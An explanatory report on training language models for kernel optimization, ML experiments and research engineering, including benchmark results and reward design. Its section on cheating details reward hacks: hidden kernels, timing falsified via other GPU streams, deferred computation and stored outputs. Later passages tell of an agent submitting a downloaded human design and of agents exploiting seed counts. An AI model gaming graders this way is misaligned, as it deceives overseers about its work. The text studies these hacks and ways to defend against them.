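The systems can't be ranked by these results because the tests differ. Kevin's figures are for the best of 16 rollouts on each task. On average, only 46% of its rollouts were correct, up from 11%. CUDA Agent's figures are for the fastest kernel from a rollout of up to 200 turns, whereas GPT-5 had a single attempt. The geometric means also leave out incorrect kernels, so when training enables a model to solve harder problems with slow kernels, those kernels lower its average.

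CUDA-L1's result is weaker evidence of a general skill because, as Dai and colleagues point out, its developers trained and tested it on the same 250 problems. It found fast kernels for them, but that doesn't show how well it would do on new ones. Search also improved results a lot without any training. DeepSeek-R1, an ordinary reasoning model, beat the reference on 18 problems unaided and on 162 when Li and colleagues showed it earlier kernels and their scores.

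CUDA Agent is the best evidence that practice can make this skill arrive earlier. Its training set excluded close matches to the test problems, and the gain was large even against torch.compile. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, working with the same tools, beat torch.compile on 66.4% of the problems, about 30 percentage points less than CUDA Agent. We don't know how much kernel practice Claude had already had, so this can't be treated as a comparison between a trained model and an untrained one.

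Reinforcement learning also needed a base model that could already write some working kernels. Baronio and colleagues first tried a 7-billion-parameter model, which cheated often and failed to learn. At Makora, the reward for small Qwen models levelled off quickly. Even Seed1.6 collapsed after 17 training steps. Reinforcement learning remained stable when Dai and colleagues first trained Seed1.6 on single attempts and then on its own successful rollouts.

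The choice of tasks mattered as well as their number. In a separate test, Tehrani and colleagues trained GPT-5 on 100 KernelBench problems, and it got 56.6% of the remaining ones correct, close to the 58.4% it got after training on 1,000 problems from elsewhere. Training on 100 random problems from elsewhere raised its score only from 36.1% to 41.0%. Training helped most on tasks similar to the training tasks, so a developer that wants help with its own kernels has good reason to build tasks from its own code.

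### Why an average speedup misleads

CUDA-L1's mean speedup was 3.12x, but its median was 1.42x, and three-quarters of its kernels had speedups of 2.25x or less. The largest speedup was 120x, and the mean of the other 249 was about 2.65x.

Such outliers often come from a reference program that does unnecessary work. On one problem, CUDA-L1 had to multiply a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except along its diagonal, by an ordinary matrix. The reference built the whole diagonal matrix and multiplied by all its zeros. CUDA-L1 instead scaled each row of the other matrix and got a 64x speedup. The speedup is real, but it is weak evidence of how much faster the model could make a kernel that experts had already tuned.

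When Li and colleagues ran the same kernels on a newer GPU, the H100, the median speedup fell to 1.32x, but the mean rose to 3.85x and the largest speedup was now 368x.

A geometric mean is less sensitive to outliers. With it, a doubling and a halving of speed also cancel out, whereas the ordinary mean of 2x and 0.5x is 1.25x. Neither average measures how much time a user saves. If one operation takes 1 ms and another 99 ms, a 100x speedup on the short one gives an ordinary mean of 50.5x but reduces the total time by only about 1%.

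### How models cheat

The simplest reward hack is to wrap PyTorch's own operation in new code and return its result, which is correct and runs at about 1.0x the baseline speed. Under Kevin's reward this scores 1.3, while a real kernel with one small mistake scores 0. Baronio and colleagues also found models putting a broken kernel inside an error handler that fell back on PyTorch, or leaving their own code empty so that it inherited the reference implementation. If genuine attempts nearly always fail, these hacks are the only rollouts with a positive score, and training strongly reinforces them.

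A model can also write a kernel and never use it, which passes a grader that only searches the code for a kernel. Liu and colleagues found a hacking rate of about 10% on Level 1 problems for AutoTriton, an earlier model whose makers had relied on such a search. At Makora, GPT-5 sometimes ran a kernel and ignored its output, or used one to add zero to a finished result. In another case, it put the kernel in a branch of the program that never ran.

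Fusing only trivial operations is a less obvious problem, because the kernel works and its output is correct. For example, a model may rewrite the light operations that follow a convolution but leave the convolution itself to PyTorch. Liu and colleagues call this "lazy optimization". In one such case, the model's kernel accounted for 0.014% of the GPU time, compared with 86.15% for its kernels in a better solution.

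Other tricks falsify the timing. A GPU can work through several queues of operations, called streams, and KernelBench's timer measured only the main one. During CUDA-L1's early training, the model moved work to other streams in 82 of 250 kernels, which produced a false overall speedup of 18x. It also returned objects that delayed the computation until the correctness test read them, after the timer had stopped. Sometimes it made the problem smaller or reused stored results. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), agents that reused stored outputs reported speedups above 1,000x.

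### Defences and their limits

A static check examines the code without running it. Kevin's grader gave zero to any answer that contained PyTorch's ready-made operations, an error handler or the Python keyword "pass". Such rules are easy to apply, but they forbid some legitimate code. Makora's check started from the program's entry point and followed every function name to see whether it led to a kernel. This catches a kernel that the program never references, but not one whose output the program never uses.

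Tehrani and colleagues therefore also used GPT-5 as a judge. It received descriptions of known hacks and could mark a suspicious kernel as a new kind of hack. Li and colleagues used a judge model only when the reward jumped, and gave it the three most similar cases from a database of earlier hacks. Judges can recognise tricks that a fixed rule would miss, but they can make mistakes.

A grader can also record which code runs. Liu and colleagues rejected any answer that executed no Triton kernel, and the share of hacked answers on Level 2 fell from about 20% to 3% during training. Without this check, the model stopped improving after about 50 steps. *CANN Bench* (2026), which is for Huawei's Ascend chips, is stricter and gives a kernel credit for speed only if the evaluator can trace the measured time to that kernel.

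Reward smoothing limits the harm from undetected tricks. Li and colleagues limited each normalised reward to between −1.5 and +1.5. This would cut the advantage of the false 40x result in the earlier example from +3.9 to +1.5, but the false kernel would still get the highest reward in the group, and the genuine ones would still get −0.26.

Liu and colleagues discouraged lazy optimization by using a profiler, which measures how long each part of a program takes. They added to the reward the share of GPU time spent in the model's own kernels, so that replacing a major operation earned a higher reward than replacing a minor one. They also discarded training examples in which this share was below 30%, kept those above 40%, and kept a proportion of those in between that rose with the share. Together these changes substantially raised the number of kernels at least 1.2x as fast as the reference.

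This reward usually favors faster kernels, even though slower ones take up a larger share of the time. Let b be the baseline time, g the time in the model's own kernels and o the time in everything else. The speedup and the share add up to (b + g)/(o + g), which falls as g rises, provided that o is less than b. But the reward caps the speedup at 3x, and above that point a slower kernel can score higher. With b = 4.0 ms and o = 0.2 ms, a kernel that takes 0.2 ms gives a 10x speedup and a reward of 4.5, while one that takes 1.0 ms gives 3.3x and a reward of 4.83. The effect on training was probably small, because the group considered speedups above 3x uncommon.

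Some weaknesses remain even when the model doesn't cheat. KernelBench fixes the size of each input, so a kernel may be fast only at that size. Results also vary between chips. CUDA-L1's median speedup fell from 1.42x on the A100, the GPU it trained on, to 1.18x on the RTX 3090. Measuring speedup against eager mode can also overstate how good a model is. The larger Dr. Kernel model produced correct Level 2 kernels at least 1.2x as fast as eager mode in 25.6% of attempts, but at least 1.2x as fast as torch.compile in only 1.9%.

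*RealisticTritonBench* (2026) addresses part of this by testing each kernel inside a complete AI framework, where stale or missing results soon make the whole model's answers wrong and work hidden on another stream still delays those answers. But the environment specifies which operation to speed up, so a model that practises there doesn't learn to decide which operation in a large system is worth the effort.

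### Frontier models in late 2026

By September 2026, a frontier model could write correct kernels for most standard operations, but those kernels were less often faster than PyTorch's. The best model Agarwal and colleagues tested solved 91.1% of the 56 Level 1 problems correctly and produced a verified speedup on 22. The best open-weight model solved 30.4% correctly and produced a verified speedup on three. *KernelZero* (2026) reports that targeted training closes much of the gap between small and large models, though kernels twice as fast as the reference remained rare at Level 2.

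Frontier models have also improved quickly on operations that experts have already tuned. *AI as a Compiler* (2026) tested whether models could do the work of Triton's compiler, which translates Triton programs into code for a particular GPU. On matrix multiplication, GPT-5.4's code ran at 0.73 times the speed of the compiler's, GPT-5.6 Sol's at 0.97 times, and GPT-6 Astra's at the same speed. Agents can also do much of the optimization alone. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, people designed the tests and workflow and stepped in only when progress stalled, but did not review or edit the kernel code.

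The broadest recent test is *Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), which gave six models 25 tasks in speeding up AI training and serving. On the 11 tasks that involved a single operation, each model had 12 hours. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best result of the six models on nine of them, but this ranking doesn't include human engineers. *Infrathon* did compare Claude with people on a larger task, compressing the data that a video model keeps in memory. Claude's method compressed the data by a factor of 19.86 on average, compared with 6.82 for the human design, and gave better video quality.

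Claude had first tried to submit a file from the human design, which it had downloaded from the internet, but a reviewing model, GPT-6.1 Sol, rejected the file. On another task, Claude and a DeepSeek model passed the public tests with a method that did two steps in the wrong order. Their numerical errors were less than 40% of the permitted limit, so only a check against the written instructions revealed the problem. Models made innocent mistakes too. A Qwen model compared 20 versions of a kernel before it noticed that every test had run the same stored copy.

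Hu and colleagues also compared one long run with four runs a quarter as long, using two models and the same total GPU time. The best short run about matched the long run on single operations (102.6% of its performance) but reached only 77.3% of its performance on complete training and serving systems.

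## Building an environment for running machine-learning experiments

Much of AI research consists of experiments in which a researcher changes the data, the model or the training method, trains again and checks whether the score improved. The results are uncertain, whereas a faster kernel computes the same result as the one it replaces. In an environment for this work, a language model receives a dataset and a metric, which is a formula for scoring predictions. It writes and runs a program that trains another, usually much smaller, model on the data, then submits predictions for held-out examples, whose answers it can't see. The grader compares the predictions with the answers.

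Most of these tasks come from Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the best predictions from a dataset. OpenAI's benchmark MLE-bench turns 75 past competitions into tasks that a model can do offline. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) describes how the benchmark splits each competition's training data into a new training set and a private test set. The grader compares the model's score with the human competitors' scores and awards a bronze, silver or gold medal if the model would have ranked high enough. Many researchers use only MLE-bench Lite, the 22 easiest tasks.

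*MLE-Dojo* (Qiang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) collects over 200 Kaggle competitions for training models as well as testing them. The model runs a program, gets back the errors or the score, and revises the program. It has to prepare data, choose a structure for the model it is building, tune that model's settings and fix bugs. The eight frontier models tested in the paper improved their programs over several rounds but struggled with long solutions and complicated errors.

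### A leaf-recognition task, step by step

In one MLE-bench Lite task, a program must identify which of 99 species a leaf belongs to, given a picture of it and 192 measurements of its margin, shape and texture. The metric is log loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the program gave to the correct species. Lower is better. Giving every species the same probability scores ln 99, or about 4.6, while giving the correct one 90% every time scores about 0.11.

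*Frontis-MA1* (2026), from Frontis.AI and Tsinghua University, describes how a model trained for such work improved its program over 12 hours of running time. The model measured its progress on validation data, which it had set aside from the training set.

| Step | Change to the program | Log loss on validation data |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Fixed how it encoded the species and split the data | 0.446 |
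| 4 | Fixed the image model so that it covered all 99 species | 0.237 |
| 11 | Combined image features with the measurements | 0.175 |
| 15 | Merged two earlier programs | 0.131 |
| 29 | Merged programs again and varied the training images more | 0.083 |
| 45 | Switched to a stronger image model | 0.030 |

On the private test set, the best of three runs beat about 95% of the human competitors and won a bronze medal.

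Choosing the validation data is part of the skill. In another competition, the task is to predict whether a Reddit comment breaks a given rule, and the test includes rules that don't appear in the training data. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* describes a solution in which the program holds out one rule at a time, so that its validation score reflects how well it handles an unfamiliar rule. A random split would have overstated the program's performance.

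Scores from different competitions need a common scale before a training system can use them together. MLE-Dojo's HumanRank score is 1 − p/N, where p is the program's place among N human competitors, so 100th place out of 1,000 gives 0.9.

### Attempts that take minutes or hours

The operations in kernel tasks usually take milliseconds. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) reports an average run time of 196 seconds for programs that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for MLE-bench tasks. A rollout can include many such programs. If each of 8 rollouts in a group runs 20, one task uses 8.7 hours of machine time before the language model is updated once. Even if the rollouts run in parallel, the update has to wait more than an hour.

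To avoid leaving machines idle, many training systems update the language model as results arrive. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Yang, He-Yueya and Liang, 2026) found that this favours quick, weak solutions. On a task to predict which requests for free pizza would succeed, the model settled on logistic regression, a simple statistical method. The logistic regression program ran in under a second and scored 0.64, while slower programs reached 0.65.

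Suppose one worker, a machine that runs the model's programs, spends an hour on attempts that take one minute each, while another spends the hour on a better method that takes ten minutes per attempt. The first worker finishes 60 attempts, and the second finishes six, each with twice the advantage of one of the first worker's attempts.

| | One-minute method | Ten-minute method |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts in an hour | 60 | 6 |
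| Advantage of each attempt | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Total reinforcement, unweighted | 30 | 6 |
| Total reinforcement, weighted by minutes | 30 | 60 |

Without weights, the weaker method gets five times as much reinforcement as the better one. Yang and colleagues multiply each attempt's contribution to the update by its running time. This cancels the difference in the number of attempts, so the better method gets twice as much reinforcement as the weaker one. They also divide by the average running time in the batch to keep updates from becoming too large.

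This arithmetic assumes that both methods get equal machine time. The bias arises when updates go ahead without the slow attempts, or when those attempts hit a time limit. If workers picked methods at random and training waited for every attempt to finish, each method would appear as often as the model chose it, so there would be no bias to correct. Weighting by running time can therefore correct too much or too little in a real system. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the weighting improved the best solutions by 3.85% on average, and the programs still became faster as training went on.

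Yang later took almost the opposite approach. Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, subtract a charge for time from the reward:

adjusted reward = r − ρδ

where r is the score, δ is the running time and ρ is an estimate of how much reward the model could earn per unit of time. If ρ is 0.01 per minute, a program that scores 0.80 in two minutes gets 0.78, and one that scores 0.85 in twenty minutes gets 0.65. But a program that crashes on its first line costs almost nothing, so it could beat an honest attempt. Tian and Yang therefore charge every failure for the full time limit and give it a penalty of −10.

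Within the same time budget, this method did 19.2% better on average than ordinary reinforcement learning on MLE-bench Lite, excluding the tasks with the largest and smallest gains. On a task about identifying who wrote horror stories, it found a program that ran in 5 seconds with a log loss of 0.469, while ordinary training produced one that took 13 seconds and had a log loss of 0.727. Penalizing running time makes sense for a developer that pays for thousands of experiments, but if only the best final result matters, it could discourage slow methods that produce better results.

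Zhou and colleagues at Meta shortened the experiments instead. They used AI agents to turn 60 MLE-bench tasks into 848 artificial ones with only 50 to 200 examples each. One agent moves the structure of an existing task to another subject, for instance from classifying animals to grading road damage. It invents a hidden rule for the answers, such as one linking the severity of the damage to the share of edge pixels in the picture, and adds blur to make the task harder. Another agent writes a program that generates the pictures and answers.

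The average running time fell from 196 to 14 seconds, enough to make ordinary reinforcement learning practical. However, the original tasks had about 4 million examples on average, and a model that practises on 200 learns little about handling large datasets or deciding whether to stop a long run that is going badly.

*AceGRPO* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the real datasets but breaks the work into single steps. After each run, the system saves the program, its output and its score as the start of a new task, in which the model has to repair a program that failed or improve one that worked. Each run also provides a training signal, so training never has to wait for a complete 12-hour rollout.

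### Scores that change with the random seed

A program that trains a model usually starts from random weights and shuffles the data. Both depend on the random seed, a number that determines the sequence of random choices, so the same program can score differently when it runs again. Kernel timings also vary between runs, but repeating one takes much less compute than training a model again.

Suppose two programs have average accuracies of 80.0% and 80.5%, and each program's score varies between seeds with a standard deviation of one percentage point. If the scores are normally distributed, the worse program scores higher in a single comparison about 36% of the time. Averaging over 16 seeds reduces this to about 8%, but if each run takes ten minutes, scoring one program takes 160 minutes instead of ten.

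GRPO can make the noise worse, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If all the programs in a group are equally good, this scales up small chance differences into advantages of ordinary size, and training reinforces whichever programs were lucky. Much of this averages out over many updates, but the machine time is still wasted.

Cai, Liu and colleagues reduce such waste by choosing starting points according to σ(1 − μ), where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards in the latest group and μ is their mean. A group with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3 gets 0.15. One with a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.01 gets 0.0005, so the system is less likely to return to that starting point. However, a wide spread raises the score whether it comes from the programs or from the seeds.

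*Frontis-MA1* has a related problem. Its training system rescales scores to the range that the model has recently reached on each task. Programs with 90% and 91% accuracy get rewards 0.02 apart if that range is 50% to 99%, but 0.25 apart if it is 88% to 92%. The narrower range makes real improvements easier to learn from, but it magnifies differences due to luck just as much.

Picking the best of many attempts also inflates results. Among 128 equally good programs, the highest score will be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average by chance alone. With the one-point standard deviation from the earlier example, that is 2.6 percentage points.

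### Attempts that score nothing

A program has to load the data, build a model, train it and save predictions in the right format before it gets any score. If it fails at the last step, it gets the same score as one that fails on the first line. Most early attempts by a weak language model fail, so it has little to learn from during training.

Yang and colleagues gave partial credit for how far a program got. Before each program runs, a second copy of the language model inserts print statements such as "loaded data" after the main steps. A program that fails completely gets −10. Each expected message that appears in the output adds 0.1, up to a maximum of seven messages, so a program that imports its packages, loads the data and then crashes gets −9.8. A program that produces valid predictions gets its real score, generally between −1 and 1.

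The second copy isn't trained, because a model that inserted its own print statements could learn to print messages without doing the work. This reward hacking would gain little anyway, since printing all seven messages gives a reward of only −9.3. But the scale is flawed for metrics where lower is better, because Yang and colleagues used the negative of the score as the reward. On a task about predicting which chatbot answer people prefer, the untrained model's log loss was about 11.5, so its valid predictions would receive a reward of about −11.5, which is lower than the reward for a crash.

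Partial credit improved the best solutions by 22% on average, far more than weighting by running time did. It also helped training get started. In one run without it, on a plant-disease task, the model never produced a valid solution.

Without credit for intermediate steps, the model could also settle on a solution without machine learning. One task asks for the phrase in a tweet that conveys its sentiment and scores answers by their word overlap with the correct phrase. The model wrote a program that picked the word in each tweet that overlapped most with the whole tweet. This always produced a valid answer, so it compared well with programs that crashed.

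Zhou and colleagues rewarded milestones up to and beyond a valid submission. A rollout can earn up to 0.1 for using the required format for its reasoning, 0.3 for a valid submission, 0.1 for beating the median, 0.2 each for reaching bronze and silver, and 0.1 for gold. These rewards add up, so a correctly formatted rollout that reaches silver earns 0.9. *Sage-A1.5* (2026) describes a harsher rule, under which crashes and unscorable submissions get negative rewards.

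Stronger models need less of this help. Cai, Liu and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro on MLE-bench Lite, and both produced valid submissions on every task.

### A 3-billion-parameter model against Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 12 MLE-bench tasks. They compared it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model from 2024. Claude worked on each task for 24 hours using AIDE, a program that organises a model's attempts into a tree and keeps the best one. The trained Qwen did 22% better on average. It beat Claude on 8 of the 11 tasks for which Claude produced a valid solution.

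| Task | Better score | Untrained Qwen with AIDE | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with AIDE | Trained Qwen | Trained Qwen compared with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf species | Lower | 0.884 | 0.436 | 0.124 | 72% better |
| Tabular data, December 2021 | Higher | 0.827 | 0.645 | 0.951 | 47% better |
| Phrases in tweets | Higher | 0.027 | 0.448 | 0.596 | 33% better |
| Pizza requests | Higher | 0.589 | 0.627 | 0.663 | 6% better |
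| Plant diseases | Higher | 0.628 | 0.990 | 0.970 | 2% worse |
| Phrases in patents | Higher | 0.065 | 0.805 | 0.527 | 35% worse |

The result is good evidence that training a model on a particular task can make up for a large difference in size. The improvement over the untrained Qwen is especially clear, and on the tweet task, training turned an almost useless model into the best one tested.

It is weaker evidence about general skill, because Yang and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen for each task and tested it on that same task. Training took one to three days on eight GPUs, or 192 to 576 GPU-hours, per task. The same grader supplied the rewards and scored the final solutions, so Qwen learned from scores on the held-out data, which an agent taking MLE-bench normally doesn't see. Qwen's results are also the best of 128 final attempts. In the first version of the paper, Yang, He-Yueya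 and Liang (2025) left it to future work to train one model on many tasks and test it on new ones.

The choice of tasks also helped Qwen, since Yang and colleagues included only those on which the untrained model could already produce a valid submission. Some of the average gain reflects unreliable runs by Claude, whose three runs on the December 2021 task had a standard error of 0.315. Even the untrained Qwen scored higher than Claude on that task, and GPT-4o scored 0.957, slightly more than the trained Qwen.

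A comparison with a 2024 model also doesn't show that a small trained model could beat a current one. *Frontis-MA1* reports that by July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol won medals on 73% of MLE-bench Lite tasks using Codex, the company's ordinary coding agent.

### Generating tasks automatically

To teach a skill that carries over to new problems, a developer needs many different tasks, and writing them by hand is slow. *ML-AutoResearch* (Cai, Saeidi and Behl, 2026) used GPT-5 to create tasks from real datasets without human supervision.

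1. GPT-5 proposed 1,000 research topics, such as detecting anomalies in tables. The researchers showed it earlier topics so that it wouldn't repeat them.
2. For each topic, GPT-5 wrote a task description and named a dataset. A program searched Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets, for the closest match and dropped the topic if it found nothing similar enough. Some topics, such as games between agents, needed no dataset. This left 914 tasks.
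3. GPT-5 looked at sample rows and wrote starter code with a working baseline solution, along with a script to score new solutions.
4. GPT-5 then attempted the task. If the attempt produced an error, it either repaired the code using the error message or started afresh, with the choice made at random. Always repairing can keep a bad design alive, while always starting afresh throws away useful work. After repeated failures, the system dropped the task.

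This produced 555 working tasks. The last check only confirmed that a task ran and returned a finite score, so it could miss a poorly chosen metric or a test set that revealed the answers. The tasks varied in difficulty. GPT-5 beat the baseline consistently on 175 of them and occasionally on 185. It produced valid solutions on another 123 but never beat the baseline, and it produced no valid solution on the remaining 72.

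Cai, Saeidi and Behl collected about 34,000 rollouts from GPT-5 and kept 17,000 for training. The best filter they tried kept only rollouts that beat the baseline, so the 195 tasks where GPT-5 never beat it supplied no training examples. They also removed rollouts longer than 32,768 tokens, about 35% of the total, and found this worked better than truncating them, even though it left fewer examples.

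They then trained three Qwen models to reproduce these rollouts, without reinforcement learning, and tested the models on two collections of machine-learning tasks, MLGym and MLAgentBench.

| Model size | MLGym before | MLGym after | MLAgentBench before | MLAgentBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.911 | 0.963 (+5.7%) | 0.000 | 0.101 |
| 8 billion | 0.892 | 0.973 (+9.1%) | 0.044 | 0.215 |
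| 14 billion | 0.929 | 0.984 (+5.9%) | 0.126 | 0.420 |

The MLGym gains are modest compared with the noise. The 8-billion-parameter model gained 0.081, while the trained model's scores had a standard deviation of 0.066 across three seeds. When the researchers repeated the training itself with different seeds, this model's average gain was 4.4%. The gains on MLAgentBench are larger, and they are unlikely to come from training on close copies of the test tasks. Only 6 of the 555 training tasks closely resembled a test task by the researchers' measure, and all six resembled tasks in MLGym.

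The untrained models mostly failed by repeating edits that didn't work. After training, they escaped these loops more often and tended to fail instead because their submissions were in the wrong format. They learned by copying GPT-5, so this change shows that experimental habits can pass from a strong model to a weak one. The experiment didn't test whether generated tasks can take a frontier model beyond what it can already do. Reinforcement learning would be a more natural way to test that.

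Later projects generated more tasks and checked them more closely. *Frontis-MA1* has 5,758 tasks, of which 2,240 come from Kaggle competitions, 3,362 from other Kaggle datasets and 156 from published papers and benchmarks. A language model reviewed each task for leaked answers, wrong labels, too little data and answers that a trivial rule could find. *MLExpert* (2026), from October, adds a human review that removes tasks with unresolved problems in their labels or scoring. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) combines MLE-Dojo with Kaggle competitions that have ended, which gives it a growing supply of tasks.

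### Training on some tasks and testing on others

Three projects in 2026 each trained a single model on many tasks and tested it on the 22 competitions of MLE-bench Lite, which they had kept out of training. Their results are better evidence of a general skill than Yang and colleagues' result.

| Project | Starting model | Training tasks | Medal rate before | Medal rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
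| Cai, Liu and colleagues, February | Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | 134 from MLE-Dojo | 27.3% | 51.5% |
| Zhou and colleagues, April | Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | 848 artificial tasks with small datasets | 13.6% | 27.3% |
| *Frontis-MA1*, July | Qwen3.6, 35 billion parameters | Tasks from its collection of 5,758 | 39.4% | 60.6% |

The rows aren't comparable, because the software around the model and the time allowed strongly affect the scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won medals in 60.6% of these competitions in Cai, Liu and colleagues' tests but in 31.8% in Zhou and colleagues'.

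Small medal counts also make these results uncertain. One medal is worth 4.5 percentage points in a single run, so Zhou and colleagues' gain amounts to six medals instead of three. When they ran the same two models in AIDE, each won three. Cai, Liu and colleagues averaged over three runs, but their trained model's medal rate still had a standard deviation of 8.6 points.

Their experiment also shows how much the training method matters. With the same number of updates, ordinary GRPO raised the medal rate only to 34.8%. Reusing earlier runs and choosing informative starting points accounted for most of the improvement. After training, the model needed fewer than 4 steps on average to make its first valid submission, down from more than 18.

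The *Frontis-MA1* result is the strongest of the three. The model won 40 medals in 66 attempts after training, up from 26 before, with the same search software. A second model, based on the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3, improved by a similar amount. Reinforcement learning doesn't account for all of the improvement, because the models first learned from 26,259 examples that included solutions from stronger models. With improved search software, the larger model won medals in 71.2% of attempts, close to GPT-5.6 Sol and above the 63.6% of Claude Opus 4.8 with Anthropic's own coding agent. We don't know how much those general models had been trained on Kaggle competitions, or how many published winning solutions were in their pretraining data.

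Kaggle competitions also differ from the work of a frontier AI company. In the *Frontis-MA1* collection, 87% of tasks ask the model to predict a category or a number, and every task has a single metric, which much research lacks. Two tests give some idea of how far the skill transfers. Cai, Saeidi and Behl gave their models a script for training a small language model, and the models found settings that improved its loss by about 5% over the baseline. *Frontis-MA1* tested its model on ten problems from papers in *Nature* and related journals, and the model matched or beat five published results before training and seven after.

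## Building environments for open-ended research engineering

A Kaggle competition comes with a dataset, a metric and a deadline. Much AI research starts instead with an open question, such as how to train a language model with less computing power, and researchers may need thousands of GPUs to confirm the answer. Before a model can practise this kind of work, someone has to reduce it to a smaller task that a grader can score within hours or days.

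On the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, described one way to build an environment for open-ended research engineering. An AI model works in a container with perhaps eight GPUs and tries to improve the training of a language model about the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Other tasks could involve image classifiers or video generators, or require the AI to implement a particular idea for an algorithm. Greenblatt presumes that AI companies already train on some tasks like these.

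He thinks machine learning suits this treatment even better than mathematics in some respects. A model trying to halve a training time can measure its progress, but a mathematician often can't tell how close a proof is. Improvements to training also tend to add up, so a model can make them one at a time.

### Training a small language model faster

The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest of this kind. Contestants try to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a loss of 3.28 on held-out web text as quickly as possible, using eight H100 GPUs. The loss is the log loss from the leaf-recognition task, applied to the next token, so at 3.28 the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 3.8%.

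METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 77 records set by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. These records cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31x speedup. Fairly simple changes, such as adopting a new library or adjusting a setting, and moderate adaptations of known ideas together gave a speedup of about 21x. Deeper ideas added a further factor of about 1.5. One was Muon, a new optimizer (the rule for updating the weights after each training step), which the developers of the much larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted.

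A history of records can supply many tasks. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, made 19 of them by giving a model the code for one record and asking it to match the next. The score is the share of the human speedup that the model recovers:

share recovered = (old time − model's time) / (old time − new record)

If a record cut the time from 200 to 180 seconds and the model reaches 185, it has recovered 15 of the 20 seconds and scores 0.75. Without hints, models from early 2025 recovered less than 20% of the improvement on average. OpenAI's o3-mini recovered 46% when it was given pseudocode, a description and a short paper about each change. A developer could build similar tasks from the history of its own training code, which outsiders' models have not been trained on.

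Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August 2026, describes a version that counts training steps instead of time. To claim a record, the model must train its recipe eight times, on seeds it can't change. A program accepts the claim if the average loss is below 3.27859, which is 0.00141 below the real target of 3.28. That margin keeps the chance of passing by luck to about one in a thousand, which implies a standard deviation between seeds of roughly 0.0013. Even so, if a model submitted 100 recipes whose true average loss was exactly 3.28, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one passed. Prime Intellect introduced these rules after earlier agents exploited the number of samples to pass the statistical test.

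Careful checking makes training on the speedrun compute-intensive. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents used about 14,000 GPU-hours for 10,000 runs, or 1.4 GPU-hours per run. At that rate, an eight-run check takes 11 GPU-hours, and grading one claim from each of 16 rollouts takes about 180. The experiments before each claim take additional compute.

In the August test, Prime Intellect gave 18 models the same starting code and no internet access. It ran most of them at least three times and continued the most promising run, for 8.7 days in Claude Fable 5's case. The starting code needed 3,290 steps and the best human result was 2,600, so a model that reached 2,945 would have closed half the gap.

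| Model | Fewest steps | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8.1% |

The models mostly found similar ideas, and none invented a fundamentally new method, but they differed in how well they experimented. Strong models repeated borderline results on three seeds before running eight, and they retested rejected ideas after the recipe had changed. Fable 5 tried pairs of changes that hurt individually but helped together. Grok 4.5 twice discarded a useful idea because of bugs in its own code. These habits matter in almost any experimental work, so they are a better reason to train on the speedrun than the steps it saves.

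The models look weaker in other tests. In July, METR (2026) ran six agents on the timed contest, starting from the 78th record. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains vanished when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real but modest gains. METR estimated that a human contributor costs about $2,500 for each 1% improvement and calculated the budget at which an agent and a person would do equally well. The highest such budget was about $3,000, which corresponds to an improvement of about 1.2%. Above that, people were better value.

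Both tests included Opus 4.8, so newer models can't be the only reason for the difference. METR's agents started with code that people had already improved many times, while Prime Intellect's started with a baseline that people had since beaten by 690 steps. In *NanoGPT-Bench*, a test by Intology, coding agents recovered only 9.3% of the progress people had made and used most of their computing power to tune settings.

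A model may also have seen the winning changes in its pretraining data, or been trained on the speedrun itself. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed whether it trains on the speedrun. A change that helps a model with 124 million parameters may not help one a thousand times larger. Muon did help larger models too, but Prime Intellect is not strongly convinced that methods from this kind of speedrun would.

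### Finding a bug planted in a training recipe

One of the speedrun's records came from an AI system called Station, which discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the settings. People had missed this for months. Bugs like this are hard to notice because the model still trains, only less well than it should, and a researcher may blame the idea instead of the code. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel mentioned rumours that subtle bugs have spoiled several very large training runs.

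Greenblatt suggested a task to teach this skill. A builder introduces a subtle bug into a working training recipe, asks the model to find it, and uses a rubric to check whether the model identified the right bug. He said it wouldn't surprise him if developers already had such environments, but he didn't point to one, so the design is plausible but unproven.

A builder could plant a bug in a training recipe for the model to find, such as applying the learning-rate schedule to only half of a network's layers or letting some test examples slip into the training data. The builder knows the answer in advance, so the grader doesn't have to train anything. One recipe can be given many different bugs, which makes these tasks much easier to produce than new research problems.

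A model could list twenty possible causes and be right about one, so the rubric should allow only one diagnosis, or require a repair that restores the expected result. If the recipe is public, the model may find the change by recalling the original.

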